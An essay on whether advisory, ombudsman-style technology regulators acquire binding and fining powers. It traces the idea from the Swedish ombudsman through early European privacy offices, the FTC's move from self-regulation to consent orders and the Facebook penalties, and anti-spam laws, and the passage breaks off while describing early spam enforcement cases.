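# Do ombudsman-style technology regulators gain the power to punish?

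## What ombudsman-style regulators can do, and what counts as teeth

Many of the public offices that oversee technology companies began as ombudsman-style regulators, which investigate complaints and publish recommendations but cannot themselves bind or fine a company. They depend on voluntary compliance, which means that companies follow a code, commitment or recommendation that no one can legally force on them. Several of the first privacy offices worked this way from the 1970s, and governments later began with a similarly voluntary approach to spam, harmful online content and, since 2023, the safety of advanced AI. Some of these regulators have since gained the power to give orders and impose fines, while others have waited decades for it.

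### From a check on officials to a check on companies

The ombudsman originated in Sweden, and the first one was a prosecutor. By 1713 King Charles XII had been abroad for almost 13 years and his administration at home was in disarray, so he appointed a Supreme Ombudsman to take legal action against judges and officials who neglected their duties. In 1809, after Sweden deposed its king, a new constitution gave the parliament, the Riksdag, its own ombudsman, independent of the executive. According to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen's official history, *The Office was established in 1809*, this office copied the earlier one, and its holder was to supervise judges and civil servants and prosecute those who broke the law.

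Axberger (2009), in *The Original Recipe*, writing as a serving ombudsman, calls every nineteenth-century ombudsman except the first a keen prosecutor. Later ombudsmen began to criticise officials publicly in cases where they could have charged them, and a reform in the 1970s cut back officials' criminal liability so far that the prosecuting role all but ended. The original ombudsman thus moved from punishing to advising, the opposite of what advocates of stronger technology regulators want. During this transition, the threat of prosecution still backed the criticism, since an official who admitted the fault was only criticised publicly, while one who disputed it was prosecuted, partly because he had a right to have a court hear his case. The Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *A Parliamentary agency* explains that the ombudsmen can still prosecute officials for crimes in office, though their ordinary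 statements are not binding.

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, counted ombudsmen in more than 140 states in its *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019). Under these principles, anyone may complain free of charge. The ombudsman may investigate a complaint or open a case on her own initiative, with a legally enforceable right to see documents and enter buildings. She recommends a remedy and reports publicly to parliament at least once a year. She can compel the authority she investigated to reply by a deadline, but not to follow her recommendation.

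This is a reasonable bargain when the party under investigation is a government department, since the parliament that receives the report also controls the department's money and can remove its minister. Parliament has no such control over a company. Canada nonetheless extended the model to business in 2000, which Stoddart (2005), Privacy Commissioner during the first debates over it, called a "novel application" of the idea in *Cherry Picking Among Apples and Oranges*. *OPC's resumé of the report, Powers and Functions of the Ombudsman* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2011) records that critics asked why an officer of Parliament should supervise firms that Parliament does not oversee. The Canadian law also bound the commissioner to confidentiality, with an exception for disclosures in the public interest, so she could not routinely name a company when publishing what she had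 found. Stoddart defended the rule, arguing that companies will not be candid with an investigator who may expose them. But it left an office without a prosecutor's powers able to use public criticism, the ombudsman's main substitute for them, only as an exception.

### The ladder of powers, and four tests

The weakest power a regulator can have over a company is to advise it. Canada's commissioner, for example, ends an investigation with findings and recommendations that the company may ignore.

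The next step up is for the regulator to name the company publicly. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about facilities that had broken safety rules, using a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) uses the nearly random variation this cutoff produced to measure the effect of the releases. After a release, other facilities improved their compliance and had fewer injuries, and OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. This is strong evidence that publicity helps a regulator that can already issue fines, as OSHA could, but it doesn't show what publicity does alone.

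The third rung is order-making power, which lets a regulator issue instructions that a company must obey or challenge in court. The privacy commissioners of Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have this power over businesses.

Regulators can impose administrative fines themselves, subject to appeal, or ask a court to impose civil penalties. The Financial Services Authority, Britain's former financial regulator, fined firms itself. Between 2001 and 2011 it made a case public only once it had settled the penalty, according to VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*. In technology, the best-known fines are those under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

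The most severe sanction is to stop a product or a business altogether. *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (Braithwaite, 1989) gives the example of oil and gas regulators who could halt production on a rig at enormous cost to its owner.

A place on this ladder says little about what happens in practice. A legislature can grant a fining power that the regulator never exercises, or a company can win its appeal, or pay and carry on as before. "Teeth" therefore means powers to compel or punish that pass four tests:

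1. The power is in law, meaning that a legislature has granted it and it is in force.
2. The regulator uses it.
3. The company pays the penalty, after any appeal. (For an order, the equivalent is that the company obeys.)
4. The company, or others like it, changes its conduct.

These same tests apply to every later case, from the privacy offices of the 1970s to the AI bodies of 2026. The fourth is by far the hardest to establish, because companies change their practices for many reasons and regulators seldom have anything like OSHA's cutoff to tell those reasons apart.

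### The case for persuasion and the case against it

The best argument for persuasion is that it gets regulators more information. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, drew on Braithwaite's fieldwork among inspectors of coal mines, nursing homes and drug companies. Inspectors who acted like police officers learned little, while those who came as friendly persuaders got tips. A mine's safety director would take the inspector aside, point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and show him the file. Scassa (2019), in *Moving on From the Ombuds Model for Data Protection in Canada*, argues that Canada should abandon the model for business, but she grants that a company with no fear of fines or exposure may be readier to admit a mistake or ask for advice.

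Persuasion also costs the complainant nothing and keeps the regulator's staff out of litigation. Braithwaite writes that a punitive mining inspectorate will spend more time in court than in mines. Persuasion can be quick as well. Stoddart reported that mediation and early resolution had dealt with 47% of the business complaints in 2004. But closing a complaint does not necessarily change a business's practices, and a study that her office later commissioned from the legal scholars France Houle and Lorne Sossin concluded that such statistics could not show whether the office was effective.

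Braithwaite also argues that where technology changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules, regulators have little choice but to rely on persuasion, because there is no up-to-date rule to punish anyone under. He adds that punishment can reduce the goodwill of people who meant to comply. Firms that expect prosecution learn to exploit loopholes, the state writes narrower rules to close them, and inspectors pursue small, visible breaches while larger problems go unexamined.

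These methods depend on a company being at least partly willing to cooperate. Scassa points out that a company acting in bad faith can ignore the ombudsman's recommendations because it has no duty to comply. Ignoring repeated recommendations brings no added consequences. She writes that "non-compliance becomes a business option" when profits are large and breaking the law carries no penalty.

The complaint system is also poorly suited to small, widespread harms, because it relies on someone knowing that a company has wronged them and caring enough to complain. People rarely know how companies combine and resell their data, and a settlement with one complainant can leave the practice in place for millions of others. The findings set no binding precedent, so the next case starts more or less from scratch.

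Scholars disagree about how far large companies belong in the unwilling group. Houle and Sossin found in 2010 that the Canadian model had worked fairly well with big, established sectors such as banking and insurance, but badly with small and medium-sized firms. Those firms saw privacy as a cost, and Houle and Sossin thought only a threat to profits would change their behaviour. For Google and Facebook, they judged media attention to be as important as any formal power. In 2019, Scassa thought that companies whose business depends on personal data might also need stronger measures. She reasoned, plausibly, that a company may be unwilling to give up a lucrative practice unless the law requires it to.

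### The enforcement pyramid

Chester Bowles, who ran price controls in the United States during the Second World War, thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the threat to punish the 5% was credible. These percentages are only one official's rough impression. But if they are anywhere near right, a regulator that never punishes will find that the 75% eventually stop obeying too, because they see the 5% get away with it.

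Ayres and Braithwaite propose an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the base by trying to persuade the firm. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, and if the firm still resists, it moves to a civil penalty, then criminal prosecution, then suspension of the firm's licence and finally revocation. When the firm reforms, the regulator forgives it and returns to persuasion. The width of each layer represents how often that step occurs, and most cases end at the base. The strategy of answering cooperation with cooperation and cheating with punishment comes from game theory, where it is called tit-for-tat. The political scientist John Scholz had already applied it to regulation.

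The pyramid adds intermediate steps, and most of the argument for it depends on them. Suppose a regulator can punish a television station only by taking it off the air. Politicians and the public will tolerate such a drastic penalty only for extraordinary offences, so the station can safely ignore the regulator over ordinary ones. A larger penalty without smaller ones may therefore lead to less enforcement. Missing intermediate steps also give firms a reason to delay. A firm that expects to negotiate in the end benefits from holding out, because at worst it postpones the cost of complying and at best it wins concessions. Delay stops being worthwhile only if penalties or inspections increase while the firm holds out.

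Ayres and Braithwaite describe a second pyramid for whole industries. It rises from self-regulation to rules that companies write for themselves and the state enforces, then to direct regulation with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and finally to direct regulation with automatic punishment. Technology regulation moves up this pyramid when it goes from industry codes to fines. In their theory, a government that is visibly able to move up should rarely need to, because the industry will make the lower level work.

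The evidence for the theory is suggestive. In a survey of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and his colleagues found a cluster with enormous powers that they hardly ever used, including the central bank and the broadcasting tribunal, but the data could not show whether those agencies achieved their aims. Canadian provinces offer a closer parallel. Department of Justice Canada's *The Offices of the Information and Privacy Commissioners* describes provincial commissioners who can issue binding decisions as "an ombudsman with a stick". Most use the power sparingly and settle most disputes informally, and they regard the power as essential because it gives both sides a reason to settle. This is the commissioners' own account, but Houle and Sossin, writing as outsiders, also concluded that the threat of sanctions does much more than their use. The power also has a drawback, because an official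 who decides cases must avoid any appearance of bias and so cannot press a cause as bluntly as an ombudsman can.

This is in tension with the second test. If a power works best in the background, a regulator that never fines anyone might be a great success, or it might be bluffing. Disuse alone cannot show which, so one has to look at how companies behave. The threat may well be working if they comply while the power goes unused, but persistent breaches mean that nobody believes the regulator will use it. Braithwaite himself asked how far a regulator can bluff its way to an image of invincibility. His pyramid also assumes a state strong enough to escalate. In *Responsive regulation*, a later account of the idea, he concedes that poor countries struggle to escalate against powerful corporations, and proposes that they do so through networks instead. A small office facing a very large technology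 company may be in a similar position, even in a rich country.

### When a fine deters

A firm that cares only about money will weigh the size of a sanction against the chance that the regulator can deliver it, and will put some value on delay. For a single fine, this reasoning reduces to one condition. The fine deters when

p × F / (1 + r)^t > G

G is the gain from breaking the rule, F is the fine, p is the chance that the company pays it, t is the number of years until payment, and r is the discount rate, the annual return the company could earn on the money in the meantime. Multiplying F by p gives the expected cost, and dividing by (1 + r)^t converts a future payment into today's money.

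Suppose a company earns €50 million from a practice that carries a €400 million fine. The company has a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, payment would come after five years, and the discount rate is 10%. The fine is then worth about €248 million today, and a one-in-ten chance of paying it makes the expected cost about €25 million. The company comes out about €25 million ahead by breaking the rule. If the chance doubles to one in five, the expected cost rises to €49.7 million, just short of the gain. If the regulator also collected within one year, the expected cost would be about €73 million and the fine would deter the company. With the original odds and the five-year wait, the legislature would have to allow a fine of more than €805 million to deter it.

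The maximum fine is therefore a poor guide by itself. The second test concerns p, because p is low when a regulator rarely fines. The third concerns F and t, because an appeal may reduce the fine and nearly always delays it.

The condition leaves out several costs, of which reputation is potentially the largest. British regulators announce misconduct and penalty together, so Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, could measure how far a firm's share price fell in the three days around the announcement. The loss of reputation averaged nearly nine times the fine. At that ratio, the company in the example should have been deterred. But the loss appeared only where the firm had harmed its own customers or investors. Where the victims did no business with the firm, its share price did not fall, and the three argue in their VoxEU summary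 that fines for such harm should be much larger. Johnson's result is similar, since employers seem to have improved safety to avoid costly reactions from their workers. Publicity hurts a company when somebody it depends on can respond. Much of the harm people fear from technology, including AI, would fall on outsiders.

Legal costs add to the company's expense, but they also use up the regulator's resources, so it may bring fewer cases, which lowers p. Unlike a fine, an order to change a product ends the gain, G. For a company whose revenue depends on the practice, that can be worse than a penalty it can budget for.

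Finally, some firms do not weigh the costs of breaking the rules. Regulators told Ayres and Braithwaite about nursing-home owners who so resented government instruction that they let the state close them down rather than comply. No value of F deters such owners, so Ayres and Braithwaite recommend sanctions that remove their ability to do harm, such as taking away the licence.

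## From 1970: privacy offices that advise, and American self-regulation

Privacy offices were among the first regulators of computing, and their original job was to supervise governments. The West German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970. Sweden followed in 1973, West Germany as a whole in 1977, France in 1978 and Britain in 1984. None of these laws let an office impose a fine itself, but not all of the offices were ombudsmen. Sweden began with a far stronger power than advice and gave it up 25 years later. The United States had an experienced enforcement agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but no general privacy law for it to enforce.

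### Advisers in Hesse and West Germany

Hesse's law grew out of a government planning project. Under its "Great Hessen plan" of 1965, the state began collecting data on a large scale to guide economic and social policy, and in 1969 it authorised a single computer system for state and municipal records. By then enthusiasm for automation was fading. According to *National Data Protection Laws before 1980* (2019), the debate centred on fears for people's privacy and fears that the computers would give ministers more information than the parliament whose job was to check them.

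The second worry helps to explain the kind of office Hesse created. According to the City of Wiesbaden's *Hessian Data Protection Officer (HDSB)*, the state parliament elects the data protection commissioner for the length of its own term, and the commissioner works independently. This is very close to the classic ombudsman, and the power to advise made sense for supervising officials who answered to the same parliament.

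West Germany's federal act of 1977 also covered private business, where that reasoning is much weaker. Schütz (2022), in *Data Protection Authorities under the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, groups it with Austria's law of 1978 as a broad and flexible framework under which the authorities mainly consulted and advised. Flexibility was appealing because nobody drafting a law in the 1970s could foresee how companies would use computers. The laws of the late 1970s also gave individuals stronger rights over their data. People needed help to use those rights, so the offices began handling complaints and became more like ombudsmen.

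### Sweden, France and Britain

Sweden computerised its public records early and gave its residents personal numbers, which made files easy to link. Swedish law also lets anyone see official documents, so companies could buy personal data from state bodies, including the national statistics office. Ilshammar (2007), in *When Computers Became Dangerous*, traces the public's sudden alarm to the 1970 census. Its questions differed little from those of 1960 and 1965, but this time the reaction was fierce. Critics said that officials could combine ordinary details from several files into an intrusive picture of a person. They also objected to landlords and caretakers collecting the forms. The left attacked the sale of data first, and liberals and conservatives soon joined in.

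Sweden already had a Secrecy Act that protected census answers, but critics wanted some assurance that the protection worked in practice. This probably explains why Swedish legislators went further than Hesse. If a linked file is dangerous simply because it exists, a complaint made after its creation comes too late. From July 1973, every person, firm or public authority that wanted to keep a computerised register of people had to get a licence from a new Data Inspection Board.

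A regulator that can refuse permission has little need for fines, because the company never gets the gain that a fine would have to outweigh. But the regulator has to process every application, including the harmless ones. This burden was tolerable when a few large organisations owned mainframes, but it grew as computers spread to ordinary offices.

France's law of 6 January 1978 was partly similar. Public bodies had to get the opinion of a new national commission before they created a file, while companies generally only had to declare their files. Schütz classes both countries' systems as licensing regimes.

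Britain argued about a data protection law for more than a decade. According to Schütz, the Council of Europe's Data Protection Convention of 1981, the first binding international agreement on the subject, broke the deadlock. The Data Protection Act of 1984 required organisations to register their computerised personal data with a Data Protection Registrar. From the start, the Registrar could order an organisation to comply with the Act's principles, and ignoring the order was a crime, but the office could not fine anyone itself for many years.

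Sweden eventually dropped its licences. In 1995 the European Union adopted a directive that obliged every member state to have a data protection law. The Swedish government had already asked a committee to propose how to apply it and to completely revise the 1973 act, and the committee made its proposal in 1997 (Öman 2004, *Implementing Data Protection in Law*). Under the Personal Data Act of 1998, organisations notified the Data Inspection Board of their processing, unless an exemption applied. By then, according to Mondaq's *Data Protection Laws of the World Handbook*, the old act had long been considered outdated.

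### Flaherty's case for advisers

The Canadian historian David Flaherty made the best-known argument for the advisory model. In *Protecting Privacy in Surveillance Societies* (1989) he compared privacy protection in West Germany, Sweden, France, Canada and the United States, and preferred the West German approach. His main objection to licensing was practical. Schütz cites his finding that the Swedish and French procedures were so bureaucratic that they kept the authorities from other tasks, some of them more important. Staff who are processing applications have less time to inspect a police database or criticise a bill.

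Sweden's later retreat supports him on this point. But Spiros Simitis, who created Hesse's law and ran its office from 1975 to 1991, was less satisfied with the German model. He and his co-authors argue in a legal commentary, which Schütz summarises, that none of the early models worked as well as legislators had hoped. Germany's provisions were so vague that organisations could exploit differing and even contradictory interpretations. An office that only advises can't settle such a disagreement, because the organisation can follow its own lawyer's view instead.

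Flaherty's comparison also has a gap, because none of his five countries had a national regulator that could issue orders without routinely licensing files. Licensing is one way to have power over a company, and most of its burden comes from checking everyone in advance. A regulator with order-making power can wait until something goes wrong, as some of Canada's provincial commissioners do. His evidence is therefore much stronger against routine licensing than against penalties.

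The quality of leadership also makes the comparison harder. Schütz complains that most research on privacy offices describes them but rarely explains their behavior. One exception he discusses is a 2011 comparison of the French and Italian authorities by the political scientist Maria Stella Righettini, who concluded that leadership best explained the differences in what they achieved. If that is true more widely, a persuasive commissioner may make a weak office look well designed.

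The advisory offices gained standing with the state. In 1983 the West German Constitutional Court overturned the national census law and recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which is a person's right to control the use of data about them. The court wrote that independent data protection authorities were important to protecting that right, and in later decisions it put their independence on a level with that of the courts. Commissioners could now base their advice on a constitutional right, but the court, not the commissioners, had struck down the law.

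It is much less clear what the offices achieved with companies. Their example did spread, and Dutch legislators, who passed a law in 1988 after more than ten years of delay, tried to learn from earlier countries' mistakes. But Schütz notes that scholars have mostly studied the authorities' legal position and have produced little useful data on how they operate. There is no good measure of how many companies changed their practices because a commissioner advised them to, so it is unknown whether these offices met the fourth test for teeth, a change in conduct, before 2000.

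### The FTC tries self-regulation

The US Privacy Act of 1974 applies only to the federal government. In 1970 Congress had given the FTC, which protects consumers and polices competition, a credit reporting law to enforce, but it had not given the agency a privacy law that covered companies in general. When commerce moved onto the internet, the FTC chose to encourage industry to regulate itself and began to measure the results.

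It judged websites by a set of principles that American, Canadian and European officials had developed since 1973. A site should give people notice of what it collects, a choice about further uses, access to their own data, and reasonable security. A fifth principle, enforcement, requires a way to punish those who don't comply.

In March 1998, 40 FTC staff members spent two weeks looking through more than 1,400 websites. Of the 674 ordinary commercial sites in the sample, 92% collected personal information, but only 14% gave any notice of what they did with it and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. Of 212 sites for children, 89% collected data from children, and fewer than a tenth gave parents any control over it.

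The commissioners asked Congress for a law to protect children and got one within four months, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). For adults, they wanted to give industry more time, but in July 1998 they also showed Congress a model law to consider if self-regulation failed. This approach was an example of Ayres and Braithwaite's industry-wide enforcement pyramid.

In response, more than 80 companies and trade associations formed the Online Privacy Alliance and wrote guidelines, but the alliance did not monitor or punish its members. Other organisations sold privacy seals that a site could display if it followed a code. *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), the FTC's report to Congress a year later, describes these schemes. TRUSTe, the first, had more than 500 licensees and planted traceable entries in their databases to check whether they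 honoured removal requests. A rival scheme from the Better Business Bureaus could withdraw its seal or refer a company to the government, but only 42 sites displayed the seal. IBM, Microsoft and Disney said they would stop advertising on sites without fair privacy practices.

New industry-funded surveys by Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, showed many more privacy notices, but only 10% of busy sites addressed all four of the substantive principles. The commissioners voted 3–1 to send Congress a report that called legislation "not appropriate at this time".

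A year later they changed their minds. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) contains the results of a third survey, from February and March 2000.

| Survey | Collected personal data | Posted any privacy disclosure | Addressed all four principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998: 674 commercial sites | 92% | 14% | Not reported (2% had a comprehensive policy) |
| 1998: 111 most popular sites | 97% | 71% | Not reported (44% had a comprehensive policy) |
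| 1999: 361 busy sites | 93% | 66% | 10% |
| 1999: top 100 sites | 99% | 93% | 22% |
| 2000: 335 busy sites | 97% | 88% | 20% |
| 2000: 91 of the top 100 sites | 99% | 100% | 42% |

The jump from 14% to 66% overstates the improvement, because the 1998 sample came from all kinds of commercial sites and the later ones from the busiest, which were more likely to have lawyers. Among the most popular sites, which are a fairer comparison, the share with some disclosure rose from 71% to 100% in two years. Voluntary compliance therefore produced notices but did far less to improve their content. The 20% and 42% for 2000 include sites that followed the principles only in part. Only 8% of the 335 busy sites displayed a seal.

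The commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress to require all consumer websites to follow the four principles and to let an agency write detailed rules. They argued partly on economic grounds, citing one study's estimate that worries about privacy had cost online retailers up to $2.8 billion in sales in 1999. They also explained that they had no general power to make a company adopt a privacy policy.

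In a dissent attached to the FTC's *Fair Information Practices in the Electronic Marketplace*, Commissioner Orson Swindle objected to the majority's standard for success because "no numbers can ever be high enough to meet it". His objection was reasonable for access and security, which an expert committee had just found difficult to implement. But the majority also found that only 41% of the busy sites met the standards for notice and choice alone.

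Three days after the report came out, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on it. Most members seemed interested in setting some standard for notice, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*, but they considered no specific bill. Congress did not pass the general law. In 2022, Schütz still described American rules as a patchwork for separate sectors, with large gaps between them.

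In the pyramid, the regulator can escalate by itself. The FTC could show with figures that persuasion had failed, but only Congress could escalate, and companies that doubted Congress would act had no reason to fear the next step.

### From a broken promise to a penalty

The FTC still had its older powers. Since 1938 the FTC Act has banned unfair or deceptive business practices, and the ban covers claims on a website as well as those on a pill bottle. A company that makes a false statement in its privacy policy has therefore deceived its customers.

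The FTC brought its first internet privacy case in 1998, against GeoCities, a popular service for building personal web pages. The agency said the company had misrepresented why it was collecting personal information from children and adults. GeoCities settled, agreeing to stop misrepresenting its purposes, post a prominent privacy notice, get parents' consent before collecting data from children, and let people have their old data deleted. In its next case, the agency accused an investment company of promising children anonymity on a site for "young investors" while storing their answers in identifiable form.

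Self-regulation had made such cases easier to bring, because every new privacy policy was another promise that the FTC could enforce. It also gave companies an awkward incentive to publish no policy, since they would then have no promise to break.

A case usually goes through these stages:

1. FTC staff investigate a company and draft a complaint, and the company negotiates a consent order, which is a settlement with binding terms. As the IAPP (2017), the professional association for privacy specialists, explains in a guide to these cases, the company need not admit wrongdoing and usually gets milder terms than it would after losing in litigation. The FTC saves time and avoids the risk of defeat.
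2. The commissioners vote on the proposed order and publish it for 30 days of public comment. They then make it final.
3. The company lives under the order, often for 20 years, and pays outside assessors to check its privacy practices at intervals.
4. If the company breaks the order, the government can ask a federal court for civil penalties, with a maximum amount for each violation.

A company that refuses to settle faces a trial before an administrative law judge, with appeals to the commissioners and the federal courts.

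The consent order is the most important step because it converts a general ban, which carries no fine for a first deceptive act, into specific duties that carry fines when broken. Two settlements in August 2012 show the difference. On 9 August Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had broken a consent order from the previous year. On 10 August the FTC finalized its first order against Facebook, which paid nothing, as MarTech's *FTC Approves Facebook Privacy Settlement Reached Last November* noted at the time.

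### Facebook, 2012 to 2019

The FTC had accused Facebook of sharing personal information with advertisers after promising not to. According to Orrick's *FTC Finalizes Privacy Settlement with Facebook* (2012), the settlement required Facebook to stop making deceptive claims about privacy, get users' approval before changing how it shared their data, and accept outside assessments for 20 years. One commissioner objected that the settlement let the company deny the allegations. The FTC warned that any future violation could cost Facebook up to $16,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC approves settlement with Facebook on user privacy*.

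According to the FTC (2019), the company soon broke the order. In May 2012, while the order was awaiting final approval, Facebook had added a warning to its main privacy settings page that apps used by people's friends could also receive their information. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed the warning but kept sharing the data. Even users who chose the strictest sharing settings were exposed unless they found a separate page for apps and opted out there. In April 2014 the company announced that it would stop giving developers data about app users' friends, but it privately told existing developers that they could continue for another year. The FTC alleged that some of this sharing continued until at least June 2018.

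Outside assessors were supposed to check Facebook's privacy programme every two years during this period. The FTC opened its investigation only in 2018, after newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion, and paid after a judge approved the settlement in 2020. Earlier FTC privacy penalties had reached at most $35 million, according to the IAPP's guide, so this one was more than 140 times as large. By law, the money went to the US Treasury rather than to users.

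The case meets three of the four tests. The power was in law, the agency used it and the company paid. It is harder to say whether the penalty was enough to deter. It was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, more than twice the 4% that the GDPR allows. But it came about six and a half years after the alleged breach began. At the 10% discount rate in the earlier example, $5 billion after that delay was worth about $2.7 billion to Facebook at the start. The probability of paying at all must also have looked low in 2012, when no privacy penalty had come near that amount.

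The FTC and Facebook negotiated the $5 billion figure, and the legal maximum was little help in setting it. At $16,000 per violation, $5 billion corresponds to 312,500 violations, but more than 185 million people in the United States and Canada used Facebook every day. If a court had counted one violation for each of them, the maximum would have been almost $3 trillion, an amount impossible to collect.

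The new order went much further than the 2012 order. It created an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board and requires the company to review the privacy effects of every new product before launch. Assessors must gather their own evidence and may not rely mainly on what management tells them, which looks like a correction of the earlier arrangement. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify compliance every quarter and could personally face civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate.

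The commissioners approved the settlement by 3 votes to 2. Rohit Chopra, one of the dissenters, complained that it gave Zuckerberg and other executives immunity for their part in the violations, according to Digital Trends' *Facebook to pay a historic penalty in final settlement with FTC* (2019). Consumer Reports (2019) welcomed the action but said it would not make a real difference unless Congress gave the FTC more authority and resources. Later events gave the critics some support. In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the new order as well, and proposed to ban it from profiting from the data of users under 18. Although this was an accusation and not a finding, it means the agency did not believe the $5 billion penalty had settled the matter.

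### What the consent-order route cannot do

The largest limit is that the FTC generally cannot penalise a first offence. A company that deceives its users usually has to promise, in an order, not to do it again, and the FTC can ask for a penalty only if the company breaks that promise. In the deterrence condition, F is zero until the company has an order against it. Companies without an order, which far outnumber those with one, can therefore take the risk.

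Congress has left a narrow way around this. The Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* explains that the FTC can also seek penalties from a company that knowingly does what the agency has already condemned in an order against someone else. However, the statute excludes consent orders, and privacy cases nearly always end in them. The other exceptions are laws on particular subjects. A website that breaks the rules under COPPA can face a penalty the first time, because Congress made a breach of those rules count as a breach of an FTC trade rule.

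The FTC used to have another way of taking money from first offenders. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it ask a court for a permanent injunction, and for decades courts also used that section to make companies repay customers or give up their profits. Scott Tucker, who ran a payday lending business, challenged the practice after a court ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. In April 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in his favour in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, courts of appeals had broadly agreed with the FTC until 2019, when one reversed its own precedent.

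The FTC can still obtain refunds, but the process is longer. Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains that the FTC must first win a cease-and-desist order in its own administrative proceedings, then go to court for the money. The court must also find that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The ruling weakens the FTC most in cases of plain fraud, where customers have lost a measurable sum. Privacy cases depended less on refunds, since people rarely pay for the services that misuse their data, but the ruling still removed a threat that had given companies one more reason to settle.

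The agency does have strong investigative power. According to its own overview of its authority, it can ask a court to enforce its subpoenas, and refusing to obey the court is contempt (FTC, 2025). Its consumer protection staff use a similar tool, the civil investigative demand. These powers go beyond those of an ombudsman who must rely on a company's candour, but they produce no fine by themselves.

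Since then Congress has continued to add powers one subject at a time. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for this, and the FTC can seek penalties for a first failure. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, one of whom, Rebecca Slaughter, had voted with Chopra against the Facebook settlement. Each consent order still needs a majority vote of the commissioners, so how often the FTC uses the route depends a good deal on who the president appoints.

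## 1998 to 2026: spam laws move from industry codes to fines

Marketing calls and emails also began under self-regulation, but here legislatures eventually passed general laws. The direct marketing industry ran opt-out lists. People registered once, and members of the trade association agreed not to call their numbers. Britain's Telephone Preference Service (TPS) started as a voluntary scheme, but regulations made in 1998 gave it legal force from 1999, making it illegal for companies to make sales calls to registered numbers without consent. In the United States, the Direct Marketing Association added an opt-out list for email in 2000, which stayed voluntary.

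The email list had little chance of working. The firms that used it were mostly established ones with reputations to protect, and the worst senders never joined. Those senders also had no reason to drop people who didn't want their messages. A company saves printing and postage by not sending a letter to somebody who will never buy, but an email costs almost nothing. The criminologist Alex Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, cites one spam operation that found one buyer for every 12.5 million messages, and a sender with those odds needs as many addresses as possible. By 2003, according to a figure Kigerl quotes, 45% of all email was spam.

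### Opt-in and opt-out

The laws that followed differed mainly over consent. Opt-out rules let a company contact anyone until that person tells it to stop, while opt-in rules require permission first. To enforce an opt-out rule, the regulator has to show that a sender ignored a request or misled people. Under an opt-in rule, it can ask the company to prove it had consent, which a company that bought its contact list often can't do.

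Congress chose an opt-out rule in the CAN-SPAM Act, which President Bush signed in December 2003. A business may email people without permission as long as the message is truthful, carries a postal address and offers a way to refuse further messages. After a refusal, the sender has ten business days to stop. The Act also replaced state laws on spam. Kigerl (2015), in *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, notes that only the FTC, state attorneys general and internet service providers can bring cases. The providers have little financial reason to do so, because recipients bear most of the nuisance.

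Britain's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations, also from 2003, require prior consent for marketing emails and texts to individuals. An exception called the "soft opt-in" lets a business write to its own customers about similar products if they have had a chance to refuse. RPC's *ICO issues fines over electronic marketing breaches* (2026) warns companies not to misuse it. Live sales calls remained opt-out, through the TPS.

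Australia's Spam Act 2003 requires consent as well, and it restricts the use of address lists that software has harvested from the web. Canada's law, in force from July 2014, is also opt-in. VandenBrink (2014), in *Canada's Anti-Spam Legislation (CASL) 2014*, warned companies that the law covered even a single email to a single person.

### Four laws and their first cases

| Law | Who imposes penalties | First penalty | Among the largest penalties |
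|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: Spam Act 2003, in force April 2004 | The Federal Court, at the regulator's request; the regulator can also issue penalties itself | October 2006: A$5.5m in total for Clarity1 and its director | A$7.5m, Commonwealth Bank |
| United States: CAN-SPAM Act, in force January 2004 | Courts, in cases from the FTC or state attorneys general | The FTC filed its first cases in April 2004 | US$2.95m, Verkada, 2024 |
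| Britain: 2003 regulations, in force December 2003 | The regulator itself, since 2011 | November 2012: £440,000 in total for two owners of Tetrus Telecoms | £500,000, CRDNN |
| Canada: anti-spam law, in force July 2014 | The regulator itself | March 2015: C$1.1m for Compu-Finder | The same C$1.1m, later cut to C$200,000 |

In 2005 Australia's communications regulator, now the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), sued Clarity1, which traded as Business Seminars Australia, alleging that it had sent more than 200 million unsolicited emails, according to Kott Gunning's *Spam Act claims first scalp* (2006). The Federal Court found against the company in April 2006. APO's *Spammers ordered to pay $5.5 million* (2006) records that in October the court ordered Clarity1 to pay A$4.5 million and its managing director A$1 million. The court followed that decision in *Australian Communications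 and Media Authority v Mobilegate Ltd* (2009), when it considered penalties for a company incorporated in Hong Kong over texts that relied on fake dating profiles. Foreign registration did not by itself put a sender beyond the court's jurisdiction, although collecting money abroad is harder than winning a judgment.

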